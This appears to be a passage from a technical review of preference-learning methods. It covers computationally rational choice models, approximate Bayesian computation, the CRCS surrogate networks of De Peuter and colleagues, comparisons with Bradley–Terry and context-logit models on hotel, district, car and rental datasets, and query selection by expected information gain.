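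Howes and colleagues avoided repeating the inner average by storing it in a table. They sorted the rough estimate of each gamble's value into 120 levels, which gives 120³ combinations for three gambles. With 729 possible combinations of ordinal observations, the table had about 1.26 billion cells. They simulated between 1 and 50 billion sets of gambles and recorded the average true values for each cell. To predict the answers to one query, they drew a million impressions and looked up each one in the table.

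A table for pairs with two attributes would need only 9 × 120² = 129,600 cells, which is easy to fill. But each table is valid for only one set of weights and one level of each kind of error. In the chemist's case, the observer doesn't know the balance between the two weights, σcalc, ε or the two tolerances. Trying every combination of ten values for each of these five parameters would take 100,000 tables.

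### Comparing simulated data with real data

*Approximate Bayesian computation* (ABC) approximates the posterior without computing the likelihood. The observer picks parameter values, simulates a dataset with each, and measures how far each dataset is from the real data. The values whose datasets are close to the real data form the approximation. The method requires only a program that can simulate the behaviour.

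Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, applied ABC to a computationally rational model of how people search a menu. The simulated person looks for a word among eight items. Reinforcement learning, which finds a good strategy by trial and reward, works out where this person should look next given the limits of the eyes and memory. The real data came from 21 people. From the time they took to finish each search, the program had to infer how long their eyes rested on each item. It measured the distance between real and simulated times as

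d = a(mean_real − mean_simulated)² + b|sd_real − sd_simulated|,

where sd is the standard deviation and a and b are constants.

Each new parameter value required retraining the simulated person over 20 million searches, and each simulation took six hours. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth curve to the distances found so far and used it to choose the next values to try, favouring those where the distance was probably small or still uncertain.

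In the first study, a model with a resting time of 400 milliseconds, a value taken from earlier research, predicted that searches would take 1.49 seconds on average, but people took 0.92 seconds. Fitting the resting time with ABC gave 244 milliseconds and a predicted average of 0.93 seconds. Despite this close match, the fitted model searched for several times as long as people did when the word was missing from the menu.

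In the second study, the researchers measured the distance separately for menus with and without the word. They also gave the simulated person a delay before clicking, a chance of remembering the menu, and a chance of seeing neighbouring items. The most detailed model predicted 1.00 seconds when the word was there and 0.64 seconds when it wasn't, compared with 0.97 and 0.49 seconds in the data. The original model, fitted in the same way, predicted 0.77 and 1.50 seconds.

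The third study fitted a separate model to each of five people. Most of these models described their person better than a model fitted to everyone, but this is partly to be expected because the comparison included the search times used in the fit.

The first of ABC's two drawbacks for pairwise comparisons is the choice of distance. An observer who compares only how often real and simulated chemists pick the cheaper route may be unable to tell a weak preference for low cost from a noisy one. Requiring an exact match between simulated and real answers would lose no information, but such matches are rare. If a chemist gives each recorded answer with probability 0.7, a simulation with the correct parameters reproduces all 25 answers about once in 7,500 attempts, and all 50 answers in a set twice as large about once in 56 million.

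The second drawback is that the model has to be fitted again for each person. In the menu study, each person's fit took 22 hours on 60 processors. Simulating a choice between two routes takes far less computation than training a simulated menu user, but software that has to choose its next query after every answer can't run a large search each time.

### Training two networks once

De Peuter and colleagues run the simulations before anyone answers a query. They use them to train two neural networks as *surrogates*, each of which approximates a quantity that is too slow to compute directly. The first, û, replaces the chemist's inner average. The second, q̂, replaces the observer's outer average and gives the answer probabilities. They call q̂ the Computationally Rational Choice Surrogate (CRCS).

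To train û:

1. Draw weights w, choice parameters θ and a set of options x from their priors.
2. Calculate the true utilities u of the options.
3. Simulate the rough estimates ũ and the ordinal observations õ that the person would form.
4. Give û the impressions, w and θ, and adjust the network to reduce the squared error ‖û(ũ, õ, w, θ) − u‖².
5. Repeat from step 1 with new draws.

Then, to train q̂:

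1. Draw w, θ, x and the impressions as before.
2. Let the simulated answer y be the option to which û gives the highest utility.
3. Give q̂ the options, w and θ, but not the impressions, and adjust it to reduce −ln q̂(y | x, w, θ), known as the cross-entropy loss.
4. Repeat with new draws.

The target in the first procedure is the true utility, although the chemist's choice depends on the average utility given her impressions. Squared error closes this gap. Many different pairs of routes can produce the same impressions, so the network sees the same input with different values of u. If it outputs a for that input, its expected error is

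E‖a − u‖² = ‖a − E[u]‖² + E‖u − E[u]‖²,

where all the averages are over the utilities that occur with those impressions, w and θ. The second term doesn't depend on a. The first is smallest, at zero, when a = E[u], and this is the posterior mean that the chemist uses to choose. Training never has to evaluate the integral over routes. Going from routes to impressions takes only a few random draws, and the network learns the reverse direction from examples.

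Cross-entropy does the same for probabilities. Suppose the simulated chemist picks Route 1 with probability p and the network gives it probability q. The expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is lowest when q = p. Training averages the loss across examples, so one simulated answer per example is enough.

The table that Howes and colleagues built also averages true values over simulated impressions, but it treats each cell separately. A network can generalise between similar impressions and between people with similar w and θ.

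### What w and θ add as inputs

In both networks, a three-layer module turns w and θ into a list of 64 to 256 numbers, and a four-layer module combines that list with the options or impressions. Because w and θ are inputs, the software can test whether a new chemist is cost-minded or reliability-minded, or careful or careless, without retraining the networks.

q̂ is also differentiable, so the fitting program can calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the probability of the recorded answers. Direct simulation doesn't provide this. A small change in a weight leaves most simulated choices exactly as they were and flips a few, so the estimated probability stays flat and then jumps.

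The networks are reliable only for parameter values like those they were trained on. To train them for the voting districts, De Peuter and colleagues drew σcalc from the positive half of a bell curve centred on 0 with a spread of 2. When they later compared inferred weights with people's separate rankings, they used a prior for σcalc tightly centred on 25. They list only one pair of networks for the district data. If they used it for this test too, q̂ was evaluated far outside its training range, and the strong agreement with the rankings may be partly due to how the network extrapolates, as well as to the cognitive model.

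### Where the training options come from

De Peuter and colleagues consider the prior over option sets by far the most important of the three. To estimate utilities from impressions, û must in effect infer which options the person is looking at. It can learn to do this only if training includes all the kinds of options that could have produced those impressions. For example, if training includes no cheap and very unreliable routes, the network will estimate utilities poorly from the impressions that such routes give.

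For two datasets, De Peuter and colleagues used options from the original studies. They drew three hotels at a time from a list of 200, which allows 1.3 million combinations, and two districts at a time from 21,778, which allows 237 million. They invented new rental houses by drawing rents and valuations from a distribution in which the two rise together, and added some houses from anywhere in the range so that the network would also be trained on unusual cases.

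This last step also affects the simulated person, because the same prior describes what that person expects to see. If the designer adds unusual houses to improve the network, the simulated person will expect them too. The designer has to cover the whole range of options without making strange ones seem common.

In the alternative-fuel car data, participants chose among six hypothetical cars, each described by 21 attributes. Researchers had built the cars from 120 designs, but some attributes depended on the participant. For instance, they divided the price by the logarithm of the participant's income, which linked the six cars in a query to one another. De Peuter and colleagues didn't have enough information to reproduce these links, so they couldn't generate new options and trained on the recorded queries alone. Dividing their total prediction error by the average error per choice implies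 about 4,650 choices, and so at most about that many option sets. With six cars and 21 attributes, each set gives 315 ordinal observations, compared with two for a pair of routes described by cost and reliability.

This was the one dataset on which neither CRCS nor its extension predicted choices better than the linear context logit. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that the shortage of option sets made û's estimates poor. That is plausible, but the cognitive model may also describe choices among six complicated cars less well, and the results fit both explanations. Retraining the district networks on only 4,650 pairs would help distinguish them, because a similar loss of accuracy would point to the shortage.

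Route-planning software can usually generate as many routes as needed. The designer should still check that these routes resemble those chemists normally see, because the model assumes that the chemist's expectations match the prior.

### How closely the networks match the original model

De Peuter and colleagues tested û on gambles, where they could compare it with the Monte Carlo method of Howes and colleagues. For sets of three gambles, the two methods ranked the expected utilities in the same order in 92.3% of cases. Some of the disagreements may come from errors in the Monte Carlo values, which are also estimates and can easily put close utilities in the wrong order. A different ranking changes the simulated answer only if it changes which gamble comes first.

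To check whether q̂ reproduced the attraction effect, they trained ten copies from different random starting points and measured how often each copy's choices followed a decoy at different levels of calculation noise. The copies covered the same range of effects as the original model but responded less to σcalc. An observer that uses q̂ to estimate a person's noise may therefore get a different value from the one the original model would give. This matters if the observer measures σcalc on questions with a known right answer and then enters that value into q̂.

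These tests cover three gambles with two attributes and a known utility function. A designer who uses pairs can add some exact checks based on the model's two limiting cases. When ε = 1, q̂ should match Thurstone's formula. When ε and the tolerances are zero, it should give a probability close to 1 to any route that is better on every attribute. Swapping the order of the two routes should also swap their probabilities, but the described architecture doesn't guarantee this.

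### How an error in û reaches q̂

The simulated answers that train q̂ come from û. With unlimited training, q̂ would therefore learn

P( û₁(ũ, õ, w, θ) > û₂(ũ, õ, w, θ) ),

with û's mistakes included. If û overrates both routes by the same amount, the answer doesn't change. If it overrates one more than the other, it changes the answers in which the chemist's inferred difference was smaller than the error.

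If û underrates Route 1 relative to Route 2 by 0.1 in the worked example, the probability that the cost-minded chemist picks Route 1 falls from 0.92 to 0.83. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which put Route 1 further ahead in her judgement, the same error lowers the probability only from 0.990 to 0.978. Such errors change the probability most in close decisions, and a program that looks for informative queries may choose many of those.

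Small errors can also build up, because the posterior multiplies the probabilities of all the answers. Replacing 0.92 with 0.83 changes the odds between two hypotheses by about 10% if the error affects only one of them. After 25 such answers, the odds would be wrong by a factor of about ten.

Training q̂ for longer won't correct this, and a low loss won't reveal it, because the loss measures how well q̂ agrees with the choices that û implies. The designer has to check û separately, for example by running a long Monte Carlo calculation on a sample of close decisions. Training several copies of û from different starting points can expose random errors, but all the copies will share any mistake caused by missing option sets.

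### Training time and fixed query size

De Peuter and colleagues trained all the networks on ordinary processors, without graphics chips.

| Dataset | Options per query | Training û | Training q̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 3 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Rental houses | 3 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Alternative-fuel cars | 6 | 3 hours | 5 hours |
| Voting districts | 2 | 15 hours | 29 hours |

The district networks took longest even though those queries had the fewest options, possibly in part because they ran on single processor cores in a cluster, while the others ran on a laptop that could use more than one core. The times exclude the search for good layer sizes and learning rates.

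A company with many chemists would need to train the networks only once for all of them, as long as the format of the queries stays the same. The number of options can't vary because the networks have a fixed number of inputs for each option's attributes and one output per option. Adding an attribute, such as the toxicity of the solvents, also means training both networks again. The designer should therefore settle the number of options and the list of attributes before training begins.

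## Fitting the model to recorded answers

After training, q̂ gives the probability of any answer for any w and θ. The observer can now take a record of real answers and search for the values that explain it best. The usual measure of fit is the *negative log-likelihood* (NLL),

NLL = −Σ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w, θ), with the sum over all recorded answers.

An answer that the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, and one that it gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.693. A lower sum means that the model fits the recorded answers better.

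### The procedure

The steps below follow De Peuter and colleagues, with some practical details added.

1. Rescale each attribute to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the weights are comparable, and keep w at length 1. A simple way to do this is to let the program adjust an unrestricted vector and divide it by its length at every step. The ordinal observations stay in the original units, so a tolerance τₖ is still a number of dollars.
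2. Choose priors for θ. For the rental properties, De Peuter and colleagues used the same prior for σcalc as for the voting districts, and drew the tolerance for rent from the positive part of a bell curve centred on 200 with a spread of 400. They took the values that Howes and colleagues reported for gambles as a starting point and adjusted them for scale.
3. Divide the answers into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
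4. Draw w and θ from the priors, then change them together in small steps that lower the NLL of the training answers.
5. Repeat from new starting points, up to 50 in the 2024 paper, and keep the run with the lowest NLL on the validation answers.
6. Report the NLL of that run on the test answers.

The test answers have to be separate from the validation answers because whichever of the 50 runs scores best on a set of answers does so partly by luck. To use all the data, De Peuter and colleagues repeated the procedure with a different part held out each time and added up the test results.

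This is maximum likelihood, since the priors only supply the starting points. When answers are few, the program can instead minimise NLL − ln p(w) − ln p(θ), which finds the most probable values given both the answers and the priors. A full posterior is better, because 25 answers from one chemist will be compatible with many different weights w. The simplest way to approximate the posterior is to draw many combinations of w and θ from the priors and weight each one by the probability that q̂ assigns to her answers. This fails with thousands of answers, because a single draw receives almost all of the weight.

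### Why one run is not enough

With a weighted-sum utility, the NLL of Bradley–Terry is convex, so every downhill search reaches the same minimum. The NLL of CRCS can have several local minima. The same answers may fit both a careful chemist with one set of weights and a careless chemist, who relies on orderings, with another set, while everything in between fits worse. If one start in ten leads to the lowest minimum, ten starts will find it 65% of the time and 50 starts 99.5% of the time.

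De Peuter and colleagues measured the problem by fitting each model 20 times and testing every run on the same held-out answers. The table gives the average NLL per answer, with the standard deviation across runs for the two cognitive models. For Bradley–Terry and its variant, the linear context logit (LCL), it was at most 0.00005.

| Dataset | Bradley–Terry | LCL | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
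| Hotels | 0.890 | 0.831 | 0.855 ± 0.014 | 0.902 ± 0.063 |
| Voting districts | 0.632 | 0.616 | 0.628 ± 0.009 | 0.616 ± 0.006 |
| Cars | 1.575 | 1.560 | 1.620 ± 0.032 | 1.590 ± 0.013 |
| Rental properties | 0.567 | 0.562 | 0.568 ± 0.007 | 0.572 ± 0.007 |

The average run of CRCS did worse than LCL on all four datasets, and on the cars dataset it also did worse than plain Bradley–Terry. Any advantage of the cognitive model therefore depends on restarting the fit and choosing well among the runs. Software that fits CRCS only once may do worse than a logistic regression. Choosing well also requires validation data, and a chemist who has given 25 answers can spare perhaps five, too few to tell a good run from a lucky one. This is another reason to compute a posterior for her.

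### The rival models

De Peuter and colleagues compared CRCS with two variants of Bradley–Terry in which the options on show affect how people weigh the attributes.

*Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) proposes that people compare two options only on the attributes that stand out. Its example comes from a study by Kaufman, King and Komisarchik, who showed people the outlines of two voting districts and asked which was more compact. For one trio of districts, people chose A over B every time, B over C 67% of the time, and A over C only 70% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, so people should have chosen A over C at least as often as A over B.

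In the salient-feature model,

p(Route 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ wₖ(x₁ₖ − x₂ₖ))), with the sum over the t attributes that differ most between the two routes.

The designer chooses t. If t covers every attribute, the model is Bradley–Terry. Otherwise it is a logistic regression that treats the smaller differences as zero, so it is just as easy to fit.

Its predictions can be the opposite of the cognitive model's. In the earlier worked example, Route 1 leads by 0.5 on low cost and trails by 1.833 on reliability. With t = 1, a chemist with weights of 0.7 for low cost and 0.3 for reliability notices only the gap in reliability and has a 37% chance of picking Route 1. Bradley–Terry predicts 45%, and the full cognitive model predicts 92%.

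The linear context logit comes from Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*. It makes the weights depend on the average attributes of the options on show, x̄:

p(option i) ∝ exp( (w + Ax̄) · xᵢ ).

The dot stands for a weighted sum, and A is a square table of numbers to be learned from the answers. Each entry is the change in the weight on one attribute when the average of another, or of the same one, rises by one unit. Suppose a chemist puts a weight of 0.7 on low cost and 0.3 on reliability, and the entry for the effect of low cost on reliability is 0.2. When the routes on screen average 1 on low cost, her weight on reliability rises to 0.5, because she can give reliability more attention if every route is cheap.

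The NLL of LCL is convex, but the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of attributes. LCL has 42 parameters for six attributes and 462 for 21 attributes.

The best evidence for such shifts comes from a sushi survey that showed each person ten kinds drawn at random from 100. Tomlinson and Benson found that people who saw oilier selections were more averse to oily sushi. Because the selections were random, they probably caused the aversion. When Tomlinson and Benson tested the other four largest effects in that dataset individually, none was statistically significant.

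LC-CRCS puts the same shift into the cognitive model. It replaces q̂(y | x, w, θ) with q̂(y | x, w + Ax̄, θ) and learns A from the answers along with w and θ. The networks don't need retraining, because the weights are already an input. The shift could still cause a problem, because De Peuter and colleagues trained the networks on weights of length 1, and adding Ax̄ generally changes the length. They don't mention correcting for this. A designer could divide both the shifted weights and σcalc by the new length, which returns the weights to the range used in training and leaves the exact model's predictions unchanged.

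### Shifting weights or diminishing returns

With only two options on show, LCL has a second interpretation. The average x̄ is then halfway between x₁ and x₂, and the log-odds of choosing Route 1 can be rearranged as

v(x₁) − v(x₂) + ½(x₁ · Ax₂ − x₂ · Ax₁), where v(x) = w · x + ½ x · Ax.

The first part is Bradley–Terry with a curved utility v in place of the weighted sum. The last term is zero whenever A is symmetric, meaning that any two attributes affect each other's weights equally. A symmetric A therefore produces no context effect in pairs.

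For example, suppose there is one attribute, with w = 1 and A = −0.5. When two routes score 0 and 1 on low cost, their average is 0.5 and the weight is 0.75. When they score 1 and 2, the average is 1.5 and the weight is 0.25. An observer could say that the chemist cares less about cost when the routes are cheaper on average, or that she has one fixed utility with diminishing returns, in which the first unit of savings is worth 0.75 and the second 0.25. Both descriptions give the same probability for every possible pair.

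The two descriptions imply different things about her preferences. Diminishing returns are part of what she wants, and software should respect them, whereas a shift caused by whatever else is on the screen is arguably due to her cognitive limits. Adding a third route to some queries would help distinguish the two descriptions, because it changes the average without changing the first two routes.

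### Results on four datasets

The hotel data contain about 600 choices among three hotels described by price and average rating. Each participant saw one of six sets of hotels, designed to produce attraction, compromise and similarity effects. Because there are so few sets, the hotels in the held-out choices also appear in the training data. The comparison therefore tests how well each model describes choices within those six sets, not among new hotels.

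The district data contain 5,376 pairwise comparisons of the kind Kaufman and his colleagues collected, with six geometric measures for each district. The car data contain 4,654 choices among six hypothetical cars with 21 attributes. In the property rankings that Dumbalska and colleagues collected, De Peuter and colleagues counted the top-ranked home as the choice. They fitted a separate model to each of 189 people in this dataset. For the other datasets, they fitted one set of weights to everybody's answers.

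The table gives the total NLL on held-out answers.

| Dataset | Bradley–Terry | LCL | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The salient-feature model did no better than Bradley–Terry on any dataset. LC-CRCS had the lowest NLL on the properties and districts and tied with CRCS for the lowest on the hotels. On all three datasets, its improvement over every Bradley–Terry variant was statistically significant. CRCS without the shift did better than LCL on the hotels and properties but worse on the districts and cars.

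The property result is the most relevant to software that learns one expert's preferences, because each model had to fit a single person's answers. LC-CRCS beat LCL by about 8 units of NLL per person, a small but consistent gain spread over several hundred answers. The same data would allow a stronger test of whether the models infer the right weights. Participants judged each rent against their own estimate of the home's worth, so the correct trade-off between the two is known. De Peuter and colleagues compared the models' predictions on this dataset but not their inferred weights.

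### Why the linear context logit did best on the cars

On the car data, LCL was significantly better than every model except CRCS. The survey's design may help explain this, along with the shortage of option sets for training û.

In Tomlinson and Benson's fitted model, people gave trucks more weight when more of the options were trucks, and the same held for vans and station wagons. They checked the original description of the survey and found that its designers had offered each household vehicles similar to the one it planned to buy next, so people who wanted trucks saw more trucks. A well-known earlier paper that used the data had not mentioned this design.

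So the options contained information about who was answering. CRCS cannot use this information, but LCL can, because it lets the weights change with the average of the options, even if no household's preferences changed.

Software for chemists could run into the same problem. The posterior formula leaves out the probability that a person with weights w would see options x. This is harmless if the program picks queries at random or based on the answers it has recorded, since that probability is then the same for every w. But if a colleague who knows the chemist has already removed the routes she would dislike, the probability depends on w, and the effect of the colleague's selection may appear in the fitted model as a context effect.

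The car results also show why held-out answers matter. When Tomlinson and Benson fitted the models to all the car choices and measured the error on those same choices, LCL's NLL was 660 lower than Bradley–Terry's. On held-out choices, De Peuter and colleagues found a difference of only 124. Most of the larger difference is probably due to overfitting, because a model with 462 parameters can fit chance patterns in the answers.

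LC-CRCS should never fit worse than CRCS, which is the special case where every entry of A is zero. Its higher error on held-out cars must come from overfitting or from a search that stopped at a poor local minimum. How much worse it does is also uncertain, because the total of 7,345 implies an average of 1.578 per choice, but De Peuter and colleagues report 1.591. LC-CRCS does worse than LCL on either figure, and at 1.591 it would be hardly better than Bradley–Terry.

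### The district rankings

The districts dataset is the only one of the four made up of pairwise comparisons. The cognitive model, LC-CRCS, predicts its answers only slightly better than Bradley–Terry does. The average NLL per answer is 0.610 for LC-CRCS, 0.638 for Bradley–Terry and 0.693 for guessing. LC-CRCS typically gave the recorded answer a probability of 54%, compared with 53% for Bradley–Terry.

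The models differ much more in how well their weights reproduce the separate rankings, in which small groups of participants had ranked the districts in each of six sets by compactness. De Peuter and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ (unrelated to the tolerances τₖ), which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They ran the comparison with and without the penalty on the choice parameters (*regularisation*).

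| Model | Kendall's τ without a penalty | Kendall's τ with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.162 | not used |
| Salient features | 0.217 | not used |
| LCL | −0.36 | 0.286 |
| CRCS | −0.17 | 0.622 |
| LC-CRCS | −0.04 | 0.525 |

With the penalty, CRCS ordered about 81% of pairs the same way the participants did, compared with 64% for LCL and 58% for Bradley–Terry. This is the strongest evidence in the 2024 paper that a cognitive likelihood can recover what people value, not just predict their answers. The difference between CRCS and LC-CRCS was not statistically significant.

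Without a penalty, however, the more flexible models ranked the districts worse than chance. For LCL, this may be partly because the model is equivalent to one with a curved utility. A ranking based on w alone omits the curved part, which may account for much of what people value when the model is fitted without a penalty. Ranking the districts by v(x) would test LCL more fairly and need no new data.

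Other models of imperfect choice can also fit a person's answers without identifying their preferences. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) considers someone who chooses x over y, y over z, z over x, and x when all three are available. A model in which people first shortlist options and then choose can reproduce all four choices in 12 ways. A model in which people overlook some options can do it in 11 ways, which don't all give the same favourite option. The penalty has to settle what the answers don't, so it matters how De Peuter and colleagues set it.

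The researchers tuned the penalties on one of the six rankings and then reported the average over all six. Including the tuning ranking can't explain the whole result, because even if CRCS agreed with it perfectly, the other five would have to average 0.55 to give an overall 0.622. But the researchers adjusted only one penalty strength for LCL, while for CRCS they chose separate priors for the calculation noise and the error rate, which gave them more ways to improve its score. A cleaner procedure would tune on one ranking, report results on the other five, and repeat this for each ranking.

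The reported significance (p < 0.001) also needs careful interpretation. De Peuter and colleagues describe a Wilcoxon test across the six sets of rankings, but with six pairs of scores that test can't give a p-value below 1/64, or about 0.016. They fitted each model from 25 starting points and may have counted these repeats as separate observations. The repeats show that the search gives stable results, but they don't add new rankings.

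### What a calculation noise of 25 means

The penalty for CRCS kept ε close to zero, with a prior average of about 0.001, and σcalc within a few tenths of 25. De Peuter and colleagues wanted σcalc to account for the differences between respondents. If people have different ideas of compactness, their answers will vary, and a large noise term seems a natural way to represent that variation.

With rescaled attributes and weights of length 1, the difference in utility between two districts is typically between 1.4 and 3.5, depending on how strongly the six measures are correlated. Noise of 25 on each estimate gives an error of about 35 in the difference. Even when one district is better by 3.5, the rough estimates favour it only 54% of the time. A person whose estimates are this noisy but whose orderings are almost perfect would ignore the estimates and use the orderings, roughly by adding up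 the weights of the measures on which each district is ahead.

In the exact model, such a person's answers hardly scatter. A chemist choosing between the two routes in the worked example might put nearly equal weights on low cost (0.51) and reliability (0.49). With σcalc at 25, the formula from that section gives her a 98% chance of picking Route 1, although Route 2 is better for her by 0.64. Two respondents with the same weights would almost never disagree. The exact model could produce scattered answers in this setting only if the tolerances were so wide that many districts counted as tied, and De Peuter and colleagues don't report the tolerances they fitted.

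It is also unclear whether q̂ behaves like the exact model at this value. The largest of a billion draws from the training prior for the districts would be about 12. The paper doesn't mention retraining the networks for this test. Unless the researchers did so, the best score in the table comes from a network operating at a noise level about twice that.

The high agreement with the rankings is a real result, but it is unclear how much of it is due to the theory. Retraining both networks with a prior that covers 25 would show whether extrapolation played a role. An even easier check is to fit a logistic regression using only which district is ahead on each measure, not by how much. If the orderings drive the answers, this regression should recover the rankings about as well. If it does, the ordinal observations are the useful part of the model, and a designer could get most of the benefit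 without neural networks.

A large fitted noise may reflect a poorly fitting utility rather than careless choices. Moghaddasi Kelishomi examined the noise parameter of random utility models in several studies and concluded that it reflects both how inconsistent a person's choices are and how badly the assumed utility fits that person. Poor fit strongly predicted the noise even among people whose choices were perfectly consistent. This matters when one set of weights is fitted to many people's answers, because those weights fit nearly everyone badly.

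### When respondents want different things

Suppose half of a company's chemists care only about cost and half only about reliability, and all of them answer according to Bradley–Terry with β = 5. The company fits one model to their pooled answers. The table shows how often each group chooses a route that is ahead by 0.5 on one or both attributes.

| Route 1 is ahead on | Cost-minded chemists | Reliability-minded chemists | Pooled |
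|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost only | 92% | 50% | 71% |
| Reliability only | 50% | 92% | 71% |
| Both | 92% | 92% | 92% |

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the first two rows gives both attributes equal weight, although none of the chemists weights them equally. It also predicts 86% for the last row, where the true figure is 92%. The pooled answers therefore do not follow the Bradley–Terry rule, even though each chemist's answers do.

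Differences of opinion make people seem to respond especially strongly to a route that is better on everything, and ordinal observations would have the same effect. Fitting a cognitive model to pooled answers could therefore produce evidence of ordinal observations when people only differ in their opinions. This may account for some of the improvement over Bradley–Terry on the districts, where De Peuter and colleagues fitted one set of weights to everyone.

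Pooling also gives more influence to people who answer more carefully. Half of the staff care only about reliability, but if these chemists answer more carelessly than the others, with β = 1, a model fitted to the first two kinds of query puts 79% of the weight on cost.

A *mixed logit* can allow for such differences by assuming several groups of people, each with its own Bradley–Terry weights, and estimating the groups' weights and sizes together. Tomlinson and Benson fitted one with six groups to the same district data. Its predictions were wrong for about 33% of held-out pairs, compared with 38% for LCL and 40% for Bradley–Terry. This fits the idea that respondents had different notions of compactness, but doesn't prove it, because the mixture treats each answer as if it came from a new person, and mixing several curves can also imitate other departures from Bradley–Terry. On the full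 dataset, LCL fitted better than the mixture, with an NLL of 3,278 against 3,351.

De Peuter and colleagues suggest a *hierarchical model* for future work. Each person j has their own weights wⱼ and choice parameters θⱼ, drawn from a population whose averages and spreads, φ, are also unknown:

p(φ, all wⱼ and θⱼ | data) ∝ p(φ) ∏ⱼ [ p(wⱼ, θⱼ | φ) ∏ᵢ p(yᵢⱼ | xᵢⱼ, wⱼ, θⱼ) ].

The inner product covers one person's answers, and the outer product covers all people. The model now represents differences between people separately, so σcalc no longer has to account for them.

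The population also acts as a prior for each individual, so the estimate for a new chemist starts at the company average and moves towards her own value as she answers more queries. Suppose the weight on cost averages 0.5 among her colleagues, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the estimate from her own answers is 0.8. If she has given few answers and the standard error of that estimate is 0.2, the two sources count equally and the combined estimate is 0.65. When more answers reduce the standard error to 0.05, the combined estimate rises to 0.78.

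CRCS is well suited to this because the same q̂ can be used for every person. The record has to show which answers came from the same person, and each person has to give more than one. The hotel data don't meet the second requirement, since each participant made a single choice. The designer also has to choose the shape of the population distribution. A bell curve would pull the estimated weights of the chemists in the example towards equal weights, which none of them has, until each chemist had given enough answers to outweigh it. A distribution with two groups would fit them better.

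## Choosing the next question for an expert

A company can fit a model to thousands of old answers overnight, but a chemist using the software may answer only 25 queries before she goes back to work. The software should therefore choose the most informative queries.

The response model matters most when the expert has answered few questions. A flexible model such as the linear context logit can learn much of what a cognitive model assumes from the start if it has several hundred answers, but not if it has 25. With so few, the inferred weights depend heavily on what the observer assumes about how people answer. These assumptions also determine which question the observer asks next.

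### What a question is worth

Information theory measures uncertainty by *entropy*. If one of two answers has probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 when p is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. The *expected information gain* of a query x is

EIG(x) = H[p(y | x)] − E( H[p(y | x, w, θ)] ).

The first term is the observer's present uncertainty about the answer, where p(y | x) is the response model averaged over the values of w and θ the observer still considers possible. The second is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain, on average, if the observer knew w and θ. The difference is how much the answer should reduce the observer's uncertainty about w and θ.

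In a good query, each hypothesis about the chemist's weights makes one answer very likely, and that answer differs between hypotheses. An unpredictable answer isn't enough. If she would pick either option with equal probability whatever her weights, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero.

In the earlier worked pair, the observer has to decide between a cost-minded chemist (A) and a reliability-minded one (B), starting from even odds.

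| | Computationally rational model | Thurstone's model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Route 1 under A | 0.915 | 0.444 |
| Probability of Route 1 under B | 0.010 | 0.212 |
| Entropy of the answer | 0.996 | 0.913 |
| Average entropy if the weights were known | 0.250 | 0.868 |
| Expected information gain, in bits | 0.75 | 0.045 |

One bit would settle the matter completely. The same question is worth about 17 times as much under one model as under the other.

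### How a wrong model picks the wrong questions

Suppose the software could instead ask about a pair in which Route 1 is ahead by 3.5 on low cost and by 0.1 on reliability. A chemist who correctly sees that Route 1 is better on both attributes will choose it whatever her weights, so her answer contains no information about them. In Thurstone's model, however, a cost-minded chemist picks Route 1 96% of the time and a reliability-minded one 79%, which makes the query worth 0.054 bits. That is slightly more than the worked pair, so an observer using Thurstone's model would ask about this pair instead.

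The observer would also draw a false conclusion from it. Each choice of Route 1 multiplies its odds that she is cost-minded by 0.96/0.79, or about 1.22. After ten such queries, it would be 88% sure that she is cost-minded, even though a reliability-minded chemist would have given the same answers.

The harm this does depends on the other candidate pairs. If the list also contains a pair in which Route 1 leads by 1.5 on low cost and trails by 1.5 on reliability, that pair scores higher than the other two under both models (0.82 bits under the computationally rational model and 0.08 under Thurstone's). Both observers then ask the same question and differ only in how they interpret the answer.

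The opposite mistake is to assume the computationally rational model for someone who follows her rough estimates. This observer would ask about sensible trade-offs but stop too early. Its confidence reaches 99% after one choice of Route 1, so a program set to stop at 95% would ask only one question.

### The questioning loop

De Peuter and colleagues chose queries by expected information gain and tracked the observer's belief with a *particle filter*, which represents the belief as a long list of guesses. With some practical details filled in, the loop is:

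1. Draw many combinations of w and θ from the priors. Each is a particle, and all start with equal weight.
2. Collect candidate queries, from a fixed list or by generating them at random.
3. For each candidate, use q̂ to calculate the answer probabilities for every particle. Their weighted average is p(y | x), and the weighted average of their entropies is the second term of the gain.
4. Ask the query with the highest gain.
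5. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability it gave to the answer, then rescale the weights to sum to one.
6. Go back to step 2, until the expert runs out of time or no remaining query is worth asking.

The particles never move, and each bit of information from the expert's answers roughly halves the number that still have significant weight. Five million particles, the most that De Peuter and colleagues used, would be reduced to about one after 22 bits. If each answer provides half a bit, fewer than 900 of the five million still have significant weight after 25 answers. A longer session would need new particles near those that remain.

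The designer also has to decide whether to count anything learned about w or θ, as the formula above does, or only what is learned about w. If ε is unknown, a query in which one route is better on everything can score well because it tests whether the chemist makes mistakes, although it reveals little about what she wants. To count only information about w, the program averages the answer probabilities over θ for each w before it calculates the second entropy.

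Choosing the best query one step at a time can be shortsighted, because two queries together may be more informative than their separate gains suggest. In *Preference Construction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat the whole session as a sequence of decisions and search ahead through possible questions and answers. In their computational studies, this reduced uncertainty more within a limited number of questions than methods that consider only the next question.

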